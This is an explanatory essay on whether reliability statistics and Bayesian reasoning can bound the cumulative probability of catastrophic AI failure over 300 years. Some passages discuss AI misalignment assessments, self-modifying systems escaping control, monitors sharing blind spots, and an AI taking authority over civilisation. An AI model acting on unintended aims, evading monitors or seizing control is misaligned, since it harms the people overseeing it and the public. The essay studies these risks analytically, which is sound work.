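# Can a finite guarantee bound the probability of catastrophic AI failure over centuries?

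## What a bound on catastrophe over centuries has to state

A safety guarantee is a claim that a particular kind of failure has at most a stated probability of happening. Engineers give such guarantees for aircraft, dams and medical devices, usually for the working life of the product. For artificial intelligence (AI), the guarantee in question is that the total probability of a catastrophe stays low for hundreds of years. A catastrophe here means an irreversible failure on the scale of a civilisation. Ordinary safety engineering relies heavily on learning from failures. Investigators study a crash, the manufacturer fixes the fault, and the next model is safer. Nobody can do that after a catastrophe, so the evidence for the guarantee has to exist before the first failure.

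Whether anyone could justify such a guarantee depends on what exactly it claims. O'Reilly's *Basic Reliability Concepts and Models*, a textbook chapter, defines reliability as the ability of a system to function under stated conditions for a specified period. That definition already contains several of the parts that a guarantee needs. Written out in full, there are five:

- the event that the guarantee excludes, defined sharply enough that people could agree on whether it had happened;
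- the horizon, meaning the length of time that the guarantee covers;
- the probability that the event may reach, at most, within the horizon;
- the confidence that the evidence supports in that probability;
- the assumptions under which all of this holds.

A claim that lacks one of these parts is hard to assess. "At most 1%" with no time horizon could mean 1% in total or 1% a year, and 1% a year compounds to about 95% over 300 years.

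### The five parts in one certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose roughly this kind of certificate for high-risk AI systems. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require acceptable risk without putting a number on it. Under their procedure, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain of inputs, ε, within which the system must behave stably. The developer then tests the system against both by sampling, without needing to look inside it.

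The worked example is an automatic emergency brake whose neural network has to recognise pedestrians. A tool called RoMA takes one image of a pedestrian and makes many copies slightly altered by glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, the area of the distribution's tail gives the probability that a random alteration makes the network miss the pedestrian. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much the average of a random sample is likely to differ from the true average. This gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and the brake passes if the bound is at most δ.

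Four of the five parts are easy to find. The event is an output outside the certified class of behaviour, in this case a missed pedestrian. The probability is at most one in a billion per operational hour, a figure Levy and Perl borrow from aviation, and the confidence in their example is 99%. The assumptions are that the test images represent what the car will meet, that the scores are normally distributed, that failures come from random disturbance rather than an attacker, and that conditions stay inside the declared domain.

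The horizon is the exception, because the certificate doesn't set one in years. It applies to each hour of operation until someone materially updates the system or uses it in a different domain, when the developer must test again. The certified rate also stops applying as soon as road conditions differ materially from those tested.

The published evidence also falls short of what the certificate claims. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and leave the certification of a real, deployed system to future work. The main published demonstration of the averaging tool, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), tested an image classifier on 100 pictures from each of ten categories. Airplanes scored best, with a robustness of 99.91%, but the error margin was 5 percentage points, which is fifty million times one in a billion. To reach a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence,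 Hoeffding's inequality in its simplest form, for scores that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, requires $\ln(1/0.01)/(2 \times 10^{-18})$ images, or about 2.3 billion billion. A narrower range of scores reduces that number, and Levy and colleagues use one, but they derive it by assuming a normal distribution. The tool's raw output is also a failure probability per altered image, so to convert it to a rate per hour, Levy and Perl weight each kind of disturbance by an estimate of how often the car will meet it.

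### Hazard, survival and a target

The rate of catastrophe may change from one hour to the next, so describing it takes a more precise term than "the probability of failure". The hazard is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A familiar example is a person's risk of dying in the coming year, which applies only to people still alive and is far higher at 80 than at 30. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, compares the hazard to a speedometer reading of 45 mph, which gives the speed now but not a moment later. The chapter uses the term only for things that fail once, since a repaired machine can fail again and needs another measure. The term therefore applies to an irreversible catastrophe, which can happen only once.

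Cumulative probability is the probability that at least one catastrophe happens within the horizon. It builds up from the hazard over time, much as distance builds up from speed. For example, a house with a 1% chance of flooding in any given year has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage, according to FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood*.

The link between hazard and cumulative probability takes one step. Write $h(t)$ for the hazard at time $t$ and $S(t)$ for the probability of reaching $t$ without a catastrophe. To get through a further short interval $dt$, a civilisation has to reach $t$ and then escape catastrophe during the interval, so $S(t+dt) = S(t)\,(1 - h(t)\,dt)$. Multiplying these factors together from the start to the end of the horizon, $T$, gives

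$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

and the cumulative probability is $1 - S(T)$. Only the total area under the hazard curve counts. One dangerous decade can use up as much of the allowance as centuries of low, steady risk.

A process is stationary if its probabilities do not change with time. A well-made roulette wheel is close to stationary over an evening, but most manufactured products are not stationary over their lifetimes. NIST describes a "bathtub" curve, in which the hazard starts high, falls to a long flat stretch and climbs again as parts wear out. In one example from its handbook, a type of automotive fuel pump has a hazard that rises with age, and at 800 hours of use a year about 30% of the pumps fail within five years. By the same formula, only about 3% fail in the first year. Assuming a stationary process and extrapolating from that first-year figure would give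 about 15% over five years, half the true number. The flood map has the same weakness, since its 1% a year holds only as long as the climate does not change.

A fixed target makes different guarantees easier to compare. Take a cumulative probability of at most 1% over 300 years. If the hazard is constant, $\exp(-300h) = 0.99$, which gives

$$h = -\frac{\ln 0.99}{300} \approx 3.35 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per year}$$

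A 1% limit over 300 years allows a constant risk of about 3.35 in 100,000 per year, or one in 30,000. Both the 1% and the 300 years are illustrative, since no theory of acceptable risk singles them out. Per hour, the target allows about 3.8 in a billion. Aviation's figure of one in a billion would easily meet it if that figure covered every route to catastrophe and held for three centuries. The difficulty is meeting those two conditions. According to IEEE's *Hazard Function*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, anyone who knows the hazard at all times can recover the full distribution of failure times, but nobody knows even the present hazard for AI catastrophe.

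### Confidence, belief and chance

Statisticians estimating a hazard from data usually begin by assuming that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes separately from a single unchanging distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. Medical data seldom meet this assumption, as the statistician David Spiegelhalter explains in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. His example is a British trial of the steroid dexamethasone on more than 6,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. The analysis assumed that patients' outcomes were independent and that everyone in a group had the same underlying chance of survival. Neither was strictly true, because hospitals and patients differ. This hardly mattered because the effect was strong, but a more marginal result would have needed checking against other assumptions. A bound of 3 in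 100,000 a year leaves little room for such errors, because even a slight departure from the assumptions can be larger than the risk itself.

An analysis of this kind often produces a confidence bound, which is a limit computed from data by a procedure that errs at most a stated fraction of the time if its assumptions hold. Because that fraction describes the procedure, it is a mistake to read a 99% bound as a 99% probability that the true value lies within this particular bound, as Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) show in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. Their simplest example is a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. It reports an interval containing every number if the first measurement is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. The procedure is right half the time, so it counts as a 50% confidence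 procedure, even though an empty interval cannot contain the average. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, wrote that the answer is "obviously in the negative" when he considered whether the stated percentage applies to an interval that has already been computed.

The difference matters to a regulator. Suppose developers submit 1,000 braking systems, all of which fail more often than the threshold allows. A procedure with 99% confidence could pass about ten of them. All ten certificates would be false, even though the procedure had stayed within its stated error rate. Levy and Perl describe the remaining 1% as the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the certified threshold. If Morey and colleagues are right, the test alone cannot support that reading, which also requires an estimate, made before the test, of how many of the submitted systems are safe.

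That view is a prior, the probability given to a hypothesis before taking the data into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose that a stranger produces a coin, and an onlooker gives a probability of 1 in 100 to its having two heads. The coin then lands heads ten times running. A two-headed coin was certain to do this and a fair one had a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the onlooker's posterior is

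$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99/1024} \approx 0.91$$

A more trusting onlooker, who started at 1 in 10,000, ends at about 9% after watching the same ten flips. A posterior is a degree of belief, and it can answer the regulator's question about this particular system. But it depends on the prior, as does any Bayesian bound on harm from AI.

The word "probability" is also ambiguous, because it covers both chance in the world and ignorance about it. Spiegelhalter flips a coin, looks at it, covers it and asks the audience for the probability of heads. Most people grudgingly repeat "50–50", although the coin has already landed and only their ignorance is left. A 1% probability of catastrophe over 300 years can likewise mean two things. It could be a small constant hazard, with the same chance of catastrophe every year. Or it could be a 1% degree of belief that AI systems of the present design contain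 a flaw that is certain to cause catastrophe within the period. Both meet the target, but research could change the degree of belief by finding the flaw or establishing that there is none, whereas the constant hazard would stay the same until somebody altered the system.

A fuel pump's probability of failure is also a proportion, because a factory makes thousands of pumps and an engineer can count the failures, but there is only one civilisation. Spiegelhalter argues in Scientific American that outside a few settings, such as roulette wheels, gas molecules and genetic inheritance, there is no "true" probability to estimate, only judgements that people can test against events. He does offer a way to treat events as if they had real chances, taken from the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti. If a person's probability for a series of events does not depend on their order, that person should reason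 as if the events were independent and shared one unknown chance. We could then treat years like coin flips, but only if a catastrophe-free year now is interchangeable with one two centuries from now, which is hard to accept if the AI systems of those two years have little in common.

### Whether the risk is low, and whether anyone can show it

People often conflate three questions about AI risk: whether the risk is low, whether anyone can show that it is low, and whether anyone can show this in advance for the whole time horizon. Answering yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

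A risk can be low without anyone being able to show it. NIST describes the paradox that a very good product hardly ever fails, yet engineers need failures to prove how good it is. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of failures seen, and for catastrophe that number has to be zero.

The same gap appears in current assessments of AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, argues that the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims that their developers did not intend) is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because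 the models' capabilities were limited, but found the argument well short of what it would take to rule out misalignment with confidence. They reviewed only the written report, and fairly lightly, so their review is better evidence about the argument than about the models.

Even when evaluators agree that a risk is low, their judgment applies to a particular date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), whose reviewers had much wider access to non-public data, concludes that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its misalignment assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The short time frame is not a fault in the reviews, since METR was not asked to assess risk over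 centuries.

A guarantee for 300 years has to cover systems that nobody has designed yet. Tests of present systems bear on those later ones only through assumptions, so the longer the horizon, the more the guarantee depends on its fifth part. One solution might be to guarantee a procedure instead of a system, and Levy and Perl take a step in that direction by requiring a new test after every material update. But a retesting rule bounds the probability over 300 years only if someone can also show now that people will keep following the rule and that the combined errors of all the tests will stay within the 1%.

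## How a small yearly risk adds up over centuries

Retesting, like any other safeguard, would have to keep working for the whole horizon, and some researchers argue that no safeguard for AI can. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says that controlling superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans in every domain) would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says developers may do a good job with the next few models, but the systems will keep learning and eventually modify themselves, and malevolent users will interact with them. Because a catastrophe leaves no second chance, in his view, the most complex software ever written would have to be free of bugs at the first attempt and still be free of them a hundred years later.

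This standard is stricter than survival requires, because most bugs do not destroy civilisations. Fridman made this point in the interview, saying it is a big leap from unintended behaviour to the death of billions. Yampolskiy replied that today's systems already do as much damage as their capabilities allow, so failures of far more capable systems will be proportionately worse. He accepts that defenders can keep up for a while, but not indefinitely, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness in everything they have to protect.

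Remmelt Ellen doubts that AI can stay under control indefinitely. In *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen imagines a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps changing its own internals in response to the world. If only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it are safe for humans, it seems bound to end up on an unsafe one given enough time. Engineers could build in mechanisms to correct the drift, but Ellen expects these to fail because, through evolutionary selection, the changes that persist are those that keep the machine running, whether or not they keep people safe. No real machine runs for ever, but the longer a guarantee has to hold, the more the task resembles perpetual control, and Ellen thinks that in practice hundreds of years are long enough for the problem to appear.

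Both arguments draw on the way repeated risks accumulate. If the risk is the same $h$ every year, the probability of at least one catastrophe in $T$ years is $1-(1-h)^T$, which gives the following totals:

| Risk per year | 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
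| 0.00335% (1 in 30,000) | 0.33% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 28% |

The last row shows the constant yearly risk that meets the illustrative target of 1% over 300 years. If a yearly risk is divided by ten, the total risk still reaches the same level, but takes ten times as long.

Half-lives also show how demanding the target is. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explains that a constant hazard makes the probability of survival decline exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive isotope. That probability stays above $p$ for $\ln p / \ln 0.5$ half-lives, which is about a third of a half-life for 80% but only 1/69 of one for 99%. A civilisation that wants a 99% chance of surviving 300 years at constant hazard therefore needs a half-life of about 20,700 years, roughly four times as long as people have had writing.

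Small yearly risks also accumulate too slowly to explain the most pessimistic forecasts. Fridman puts Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance that general AI will eventually destroy civilisation at over 99.99%. The risk would have to be almost 9% a year to reach that figure within a century.

### When the yearly risks have a finite sum

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the risk to stay constant. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asks what it would take for anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, to last for ever. With any fixed yearly chance of destruction, the probability of lasting for ever is exactly zero. If the risk keeps shrinking, it can be well above zero. Write $r_n$ for the hazard in year $n$. The probability of surviving $N$ years is

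$$P_N = (1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_N) \le e^{-(r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_N)}$$

The inequality holds because $1-r$ is never greater than $e^{-r}$. If the yearly risks are independent and add up to infinity, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the chance of survival does too. If they add up to a finite total, the risks from some year onwards sum to less than 1, which leaves a positive probability of surviving forever, as long as no single year is certain to bring catastrophe.

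Suppose the risk is 1% this century and halves in every century after that. The sum is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which never exceeds 2%, and the exact probability of a catastrophe ever happening is 1.99%. Ord gives an example with a slower decline in *The Precipice*, which Aird quotes in *What is existential security*. If the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, whereas at a steady 1% it would last 100 centuries on average. Ord concludes that humanity needs a strict "risk budget" for its entire future. Error budgets for self-modifying AI apply the same idea when they give each change a smaller share of a fixed total than the last.

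A falling yearly risk does not by itself rule out eventual catastrophe. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the yearly risks add up to infinity, so catastrophe is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the probability of catastrophe is only about 6% after 300 years and 13% after a million.

A guarantee with a fixed horizon depends only on the total risk up to the end of that horizon. The schedule in which risk halves each century gives a 98% chance of surviving for ever, but its total reaches 1.7% within the first 300 years and so misses the 1% target. A constant risk of one in 30,000 a year meets the target, even though it makes catastrophe certain in the end. Aird makes a related point about Ord's budget: a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years. Very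 low risks do seem to persist for long periods, at least in nature. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural events threaten human existence with a probability below one in 870,000 a year, which adds up to at most about 0.03% over 300 years. That estimate draws on a very long record of natural catastrophes and of the survival of other mammals, and no such record exists for AI.

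All this weakens the comparison with perpetual motion. Conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine of any design, but as Eubanks points out, mathematics does not rule out surviving indefinitely. Yampolskiy and Ellen therefore need a separate reason to think that the hazard from AI cannot fall fast enough. Showing that most of a machine's possible paths are unsafe is not enough, because the risk depends on how often the machine strays and how reliably something returns it to safety. Nearly every position in a kitchen is outside the fruit bowl, yet an orange in the bowl stays there because it rolls back when nudged.

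Ellen's claim about evolutionary selection would settle this if it were established, but Ellen writes about such a result conditionally. If somebody derives that control is impossible, Ellen says, other researchers should try to verify the derivation, and if it holds up, that should be enough to stop the development of general AI. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues, drawing on several fields, that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and notes that nobody has formally established that it can be. Imperfect control does not establish how large the hazard is, though, and people survive many things they control imperfectly. One reader replied to Ellen that humanity is itself a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic would doom it without any AI.

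Eubanks raises another difficulty, which is specific to systems that can rewrite themselves. A robot whose first rule is never to destroy itself may have to change its rules to cope with new conditions, and it then has to check that no chain of changes will ever remove the first rule. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no single procedure can settle this for every such robot. It may still be possible to settle it for a particular robot, so the result does not show that every self-modifying system has a lasting hazard. But anyone who claims that a system's hazard vanishes has to argue from the details of that system.

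### One unknown shared by every year

The product formula requires the risk in each year given survival until then. People often have only an average risk for the first year and reuse it for later years, which gives the wrong total when the same unknown affects every year. Suppose an AI design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that causes a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and is otherwise harmless. The average risk in the first year is 0.1%. If that risk were constant and independent from year to year, the probability of catastrophe over 300 years would be 26%. Here it is only 10% of 95%, or 9.5%, and it can never exceed 10%, because a catastrophe can happen only if the design has the flaw.

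The two totals differ because survival is evidence that the flaw is absent. After 100 years without a catastrophe, the probability of the flaw has dropped from 10% to 3.9%, and after 300 years to 0.5%. The apparent yearly risk, which averages over the cases with and without the flaw, falls from 0.1% to 0.04% and then to 0.005%. The design has not become safer, and if it has the flaw, the risk next year is still 1%.

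The same thing happens in a crate of light bulbs of mixed quality. The bad bulbs burn out first, so after a year most of those still working are good ones, and the failure rate of the crate has fallen although no bulb has improved. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, explains the effect in this way, by showing that the share of strong members grows as time passes. In general, if the true hazard $\lambda$ is constant but unknown, the apparent hazard $\bar h(t)$ is the average of $\lambda$ over the possibilities that remain after survival to time $t$, and

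$$\frac{d\bar h}{dt} = -\mathrm{Var}(\lambda \mid \text{survival to } t)$$

A variance is never negative, so the apparent hazard falls for as long as any uncertainty about $\lambda$ remains.

How far the total risk falls depends on how the uncertainty about the yearly hazard is distributed. Someone who gives the hazard an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1% a year gets a total risk of $1 - 1/1.3$, or 23%, over 300 years. Three people can therefore agree on next year's risk and still get 26%, 23% and 9.5% for the next three centuries.

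Research on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, shows how easily a mixture of different hazards can be mistaken for a hazard that falls over time. Ord first proposed that agents fail at a constant rate as they work through a task. In 2026 he concluded instead that their hazard falls as the task goes on, because success rates drop more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these success rates cannot establish a falling hazard. Because some tasks are harder than others, a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising. Giving an agent the same task several times helps to tell these explanations apart, though only under further assumptions, such as that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than when they are the whole task. Researchers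 cannot use this method for risk over three centuries, because they cannot rerun the same period.

The lower total of 9.5% also depends on the design staying in use. If developers instead replace it every ten years, and each new design has its own independent 10% chance of the flaw, surviving one decade is no evidence that the next design is safe. The total over 300 years is then 25%, almost as high as for a constant yearly risk of 0.1%. Reality probably falls between a single lasting design and fully independent replacements, since successive AI models share methods, data and developers.

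Even in the most favourable case, uncertainty about a shared flaw leaves the total risk far above 1%. For a flaw this severe, guaranteeing a total risk of at most 1% over 300 years requires the initial probability of the flaw to be no more than about 1.05%. The guarantee then depends entirely on a judgment, made before anyone uses the design, about how likely it is to have the flaw.

Adding backups reduces the risk from independent failures, but not the risk from a cause that makes them all fail together. Eubanks describes someone who keeps data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second, and so on, replacing any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing every year, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever if the drives fail independently, because the data are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. With any constant yearly chance of an event that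 destroys every drive, such as a giant comet strike, the probability of lasting forever is zero. Similarly, three AI monitors that each miss one dangerous act in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their errors were independent, but could miss one in ten if they shared the same blind spot.

### The time of perils

Shared uncertainty makes the risk appear to fall, but some writers expect it to actually fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations discovering immensely powerful technology, after which some learn to limit it and "safely pass through the time of perils" while others perish. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Ord took up the idea. According to the time of perils hypothesis, as it is now called, the risk is high at present but will drop to a low level if humanity survives this period. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys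 humanity's potential, at one in six by 2100. In passages that Aird quotes, Ord also argues that the risk could decline without ever-increasing effort, because institutions and research can reduce risk for many centuries at once and there may be only a limited number of new dangers to discover, especially if technology stops advancing.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates how the value of preventing catastrophe depends on whether the risk later falls. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the expected future is worth only about four more centuries like this one, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, the same cut is worth 16 centuries. It is worth only 1.6 centuries if the risk falls to 1% instead, and 0.4 if the risk falls to 0.1% but only after 20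 centuries. The cut is therefore worth many centuries only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there.

A guarantee that starts today is even harder to satisfy because it covers the dangerous period. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% in the third, the probability of catastrophe within 300 years is 36%. To meet the 1% target, a constant risk would have to be about a third of 1% per century from the start, which is about one-sixtieth of 20%. So the time of perils hypothesis could be true, and humanity could have a long future if it survives the dangerous period, even though no one could issue the guarantee now.

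Thorstad also doubts that there is good evidence that the risk will fall. Those who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and by the same reasoning the risk should rise as technology becomes more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too few details. Political unity might help, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would look after at most 20 times as many people as each of their governments does now. By this reckoning, it would have up to 20 times as much reason to prevent catastrophes, which Thorstad considers orders of magnitude too little. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of his total of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists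 would stop a superintelligence able to take control of the Earth.

Thorstad thinks an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner is stronger. In an early paper, Aschenbrenner argued that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk would first rise and then fall, as some economists believe pollution does. Thorstad still objected that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas people worried about AI and engineered diseases blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also steer one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

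The later paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner answers the first of these objections by letting technology raise the hazard directly. A planner chooses how much potential consumption to give up for safety. Suppose, for example, that the hazard is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share of potential output that society consumes. If technology doubles and society consumes everything it can, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps its consumption constant, it uses only half its potential, and the hazard halves. Society can therefore become safer without consuming less, and if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the best policy reduces the hazard so fast that the cumulative risk is finite. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive, because stagnation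 prolongs exposure to existing dangers.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody has offered a mechanism for the fall in risk, but it is much weaker as support for a guarantee. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that survival has a positive probability under well-chosen policy, which is compatible with a total risk of 50%, and they make an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures. Thorstad's doubt about how real governments behave still applies. However, Thorstad shows only that the arguments for a fall are inconclusive, not that the risk will stay high.

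The dangerous period for AI might be very short. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an 18-month takeoff in which AI advances from automating programmers to outperforming top experts, and assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. One part of the hazard, state risk, accrues every month that a model of a given capability is in use. The other part, step risk, accrues with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The accumulation argument concerns state risk, since waiting longer adds nothing to step risk. If capability eventually reaches a ceiling, total step risk could be finite even over an unlimited future. The risk can still be large when the dangerous period is short. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, and in the model, devoting more computing power to safety early in the takeoff lowers it to 51%. If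 the assumed probability is 25% instead, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

Thorstad leaves out one way the perils might end, because it raises too many questions about AI to cover in the paper. An advanced AI might reduce the risk, for example by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other danger. That could produce the deep and lasting fall in risk that the hypothesis requires. But the AI would have to remain safe for the rest of the 300 years, and anyone who based a guarantee on it would have to show that it would do so before handing over control.

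## What years without a catastrophe can show

The fact that an AI has been safe so far is evidence that it will stay safe, and the strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record. Suppose the same AI systems keep doing the same work in the same world, so that the hazard is an unknown constant, $h$. This assumption makes past safety a better guide to future safety than it is in practice, because real AI systems change every few months.

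### The rule of three

With a constant hazard, the probability of getting through $t_0$ years without a catastrophe is $e^{-ht_0}$. A high hazard makes a long failure-free record improbable, so a long record is evidence against a high hazard. To get a 95% confidence bound, find the hazard at which a record this good would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$e^{-ht_0} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad h = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{t_0} \approx \frac{3}{t_0}$$

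Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for separate trials, with the number of trials $n$ in place of the years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular disaster. After $n$ operations without one, where $n$ is more than 30, the upper limit on the risk is about $3/n$. A surgeon with 100 such operations can therefore exclude a risk above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

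Such bounds are often weaker than people expect. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. The clean record therefore doesn't show that the new agent is at least as safe, because 167 patients on the old agent would also have no serious reactions 78% of the time.

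The illustrative target of 1% over 300 years allows a constant hazard of 3.35 in 100,000 a year. Showing at 95% confidence that the hazard is no higher would take roughly 90,000 years without a failure (3 divided by the hazard), and 99% confidence would take 137,000. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, the failure-free record must be about 300 times as long as the period guaranteed, so even a one-year guarantee would require about 300 years without a failure.

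A short record without a catastrophe is almost no help in telling a high hazard from a low one, because it is likely under both. At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90%. At the target hazard, which is about 300 times smaller, the chance is 99.97%.

### An even chance of another period as long

A confidence bound limits the hazard, but people usually want to know the probability of surviving the next century. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wanted an answer of this kind for the software in aircraft and nuclear plants, so they used a Bayesian calculation. An observer starts with some belief about the unknown hazard $\lambda$, which they describe with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

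$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$$

The observer's expected hazard is $a/b$, and the belief is about as strong as if the observer had already seen $a$ failures in $b$ years. A failure-free period $t_0$ multiplies this curve by $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, the probability of such a period at each hazard. The result is another gamma distribution, with $b + t_0$ in place of $b$. The probability of surviving a further time $t$ is then the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over the updated belief:

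$$P(\text{survive a further } t) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

For an observer with no opinion at all, Littlewood and Strigini use a flat prior that treats every hazard as equally plausible. This amounts to $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the formula shrinks to

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half, so after any period without a catastrophe, the chance of another such period of the same length is 50%. A 99% chance of surviving the next century requires a record of 9,900 years without a catastrophe, and the same chance of surviving the next 300 years requires 29,700.

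| Clean years so far | 95% upper bound on the hazard, per year | Chance of surviving 300 more years, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 97% |
| 90,000 | 0.000033 | 99.7% |

The flat prior requires 29,700 years without a catastrophe, compared with 90,000 for the rule of three, because its survival formula averages over all the hazards that remain possible. The rule of three instead requires 95% confidence that the hazard is below the limit. After $t_0$ years without a catastrophe, an observer with the flat prior is also 95% sure that the hazard is below $3/t_0$, but the expected hazard is only $1/t_0$.

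The 3.2% in the top row comes almost entirely from the prior, so it is not a forecast of catastrophe. The prior spreads belief evenly over all hazards from zero upwards, which gives most of its weight to enormous ones. With no data, it gives no chance of surviving for any length of time. By the same formula, a bridge that has stood for one day has only an even chance of standing for a second day. Nobody believes that, because people know a good deal about a bridge before it opens. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is rather unrealistic. They use it to find out how much the clean record contributes when the observer has no other evidence, and it contributes very little.

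The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, puts more weight on low hazards. With it, the chance of another equally long period without a catastrophe rises from 50% to 71%, and the record needed for a 99% chance of surviving a century falls from 9,900 years to about 4,900. Winkler and colleagues show that supposedly neutral priors give very different results when nobody has seen the event. In the contrast-agent example, their 95% limits range from almost zero to 1.8%.

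They also warn against treating a pessimistic bound as the cautious choice. A screening programme for rare metabolic disorders had produced about 13,000 correct negative results when Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, became the first baby to test positive. By the rule of three, the rate of false alarms was at most 0.023%. Using that limit as the actual rate gave Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, about a third of the 5.3% they got from their own best estimate of the rate. Similarly, after ten years without a catastrophe, 0.30 a year is an upper limit on the hazard but a very bad estimate of it.

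An observer can start with a more favourable belief, but then most of their final confidence comes from that belief rather than from the years without a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing and ask what someone must have believed beforehand to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. In one solution, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance of doing so. The same thing happens over centuries. If an observer with $a = 1$ is 99% confident of surviving the next 300 years after seeing 30 years without a catastrophe, they must have been 98.999% confident of surviving 300 years before those 30 began. They would still need to justify that starting belief, and waiting another 30 years would not do so.

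### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini were responding to requirements that engineers already had to meet. The best known was aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and the system in question may be one of many on board.

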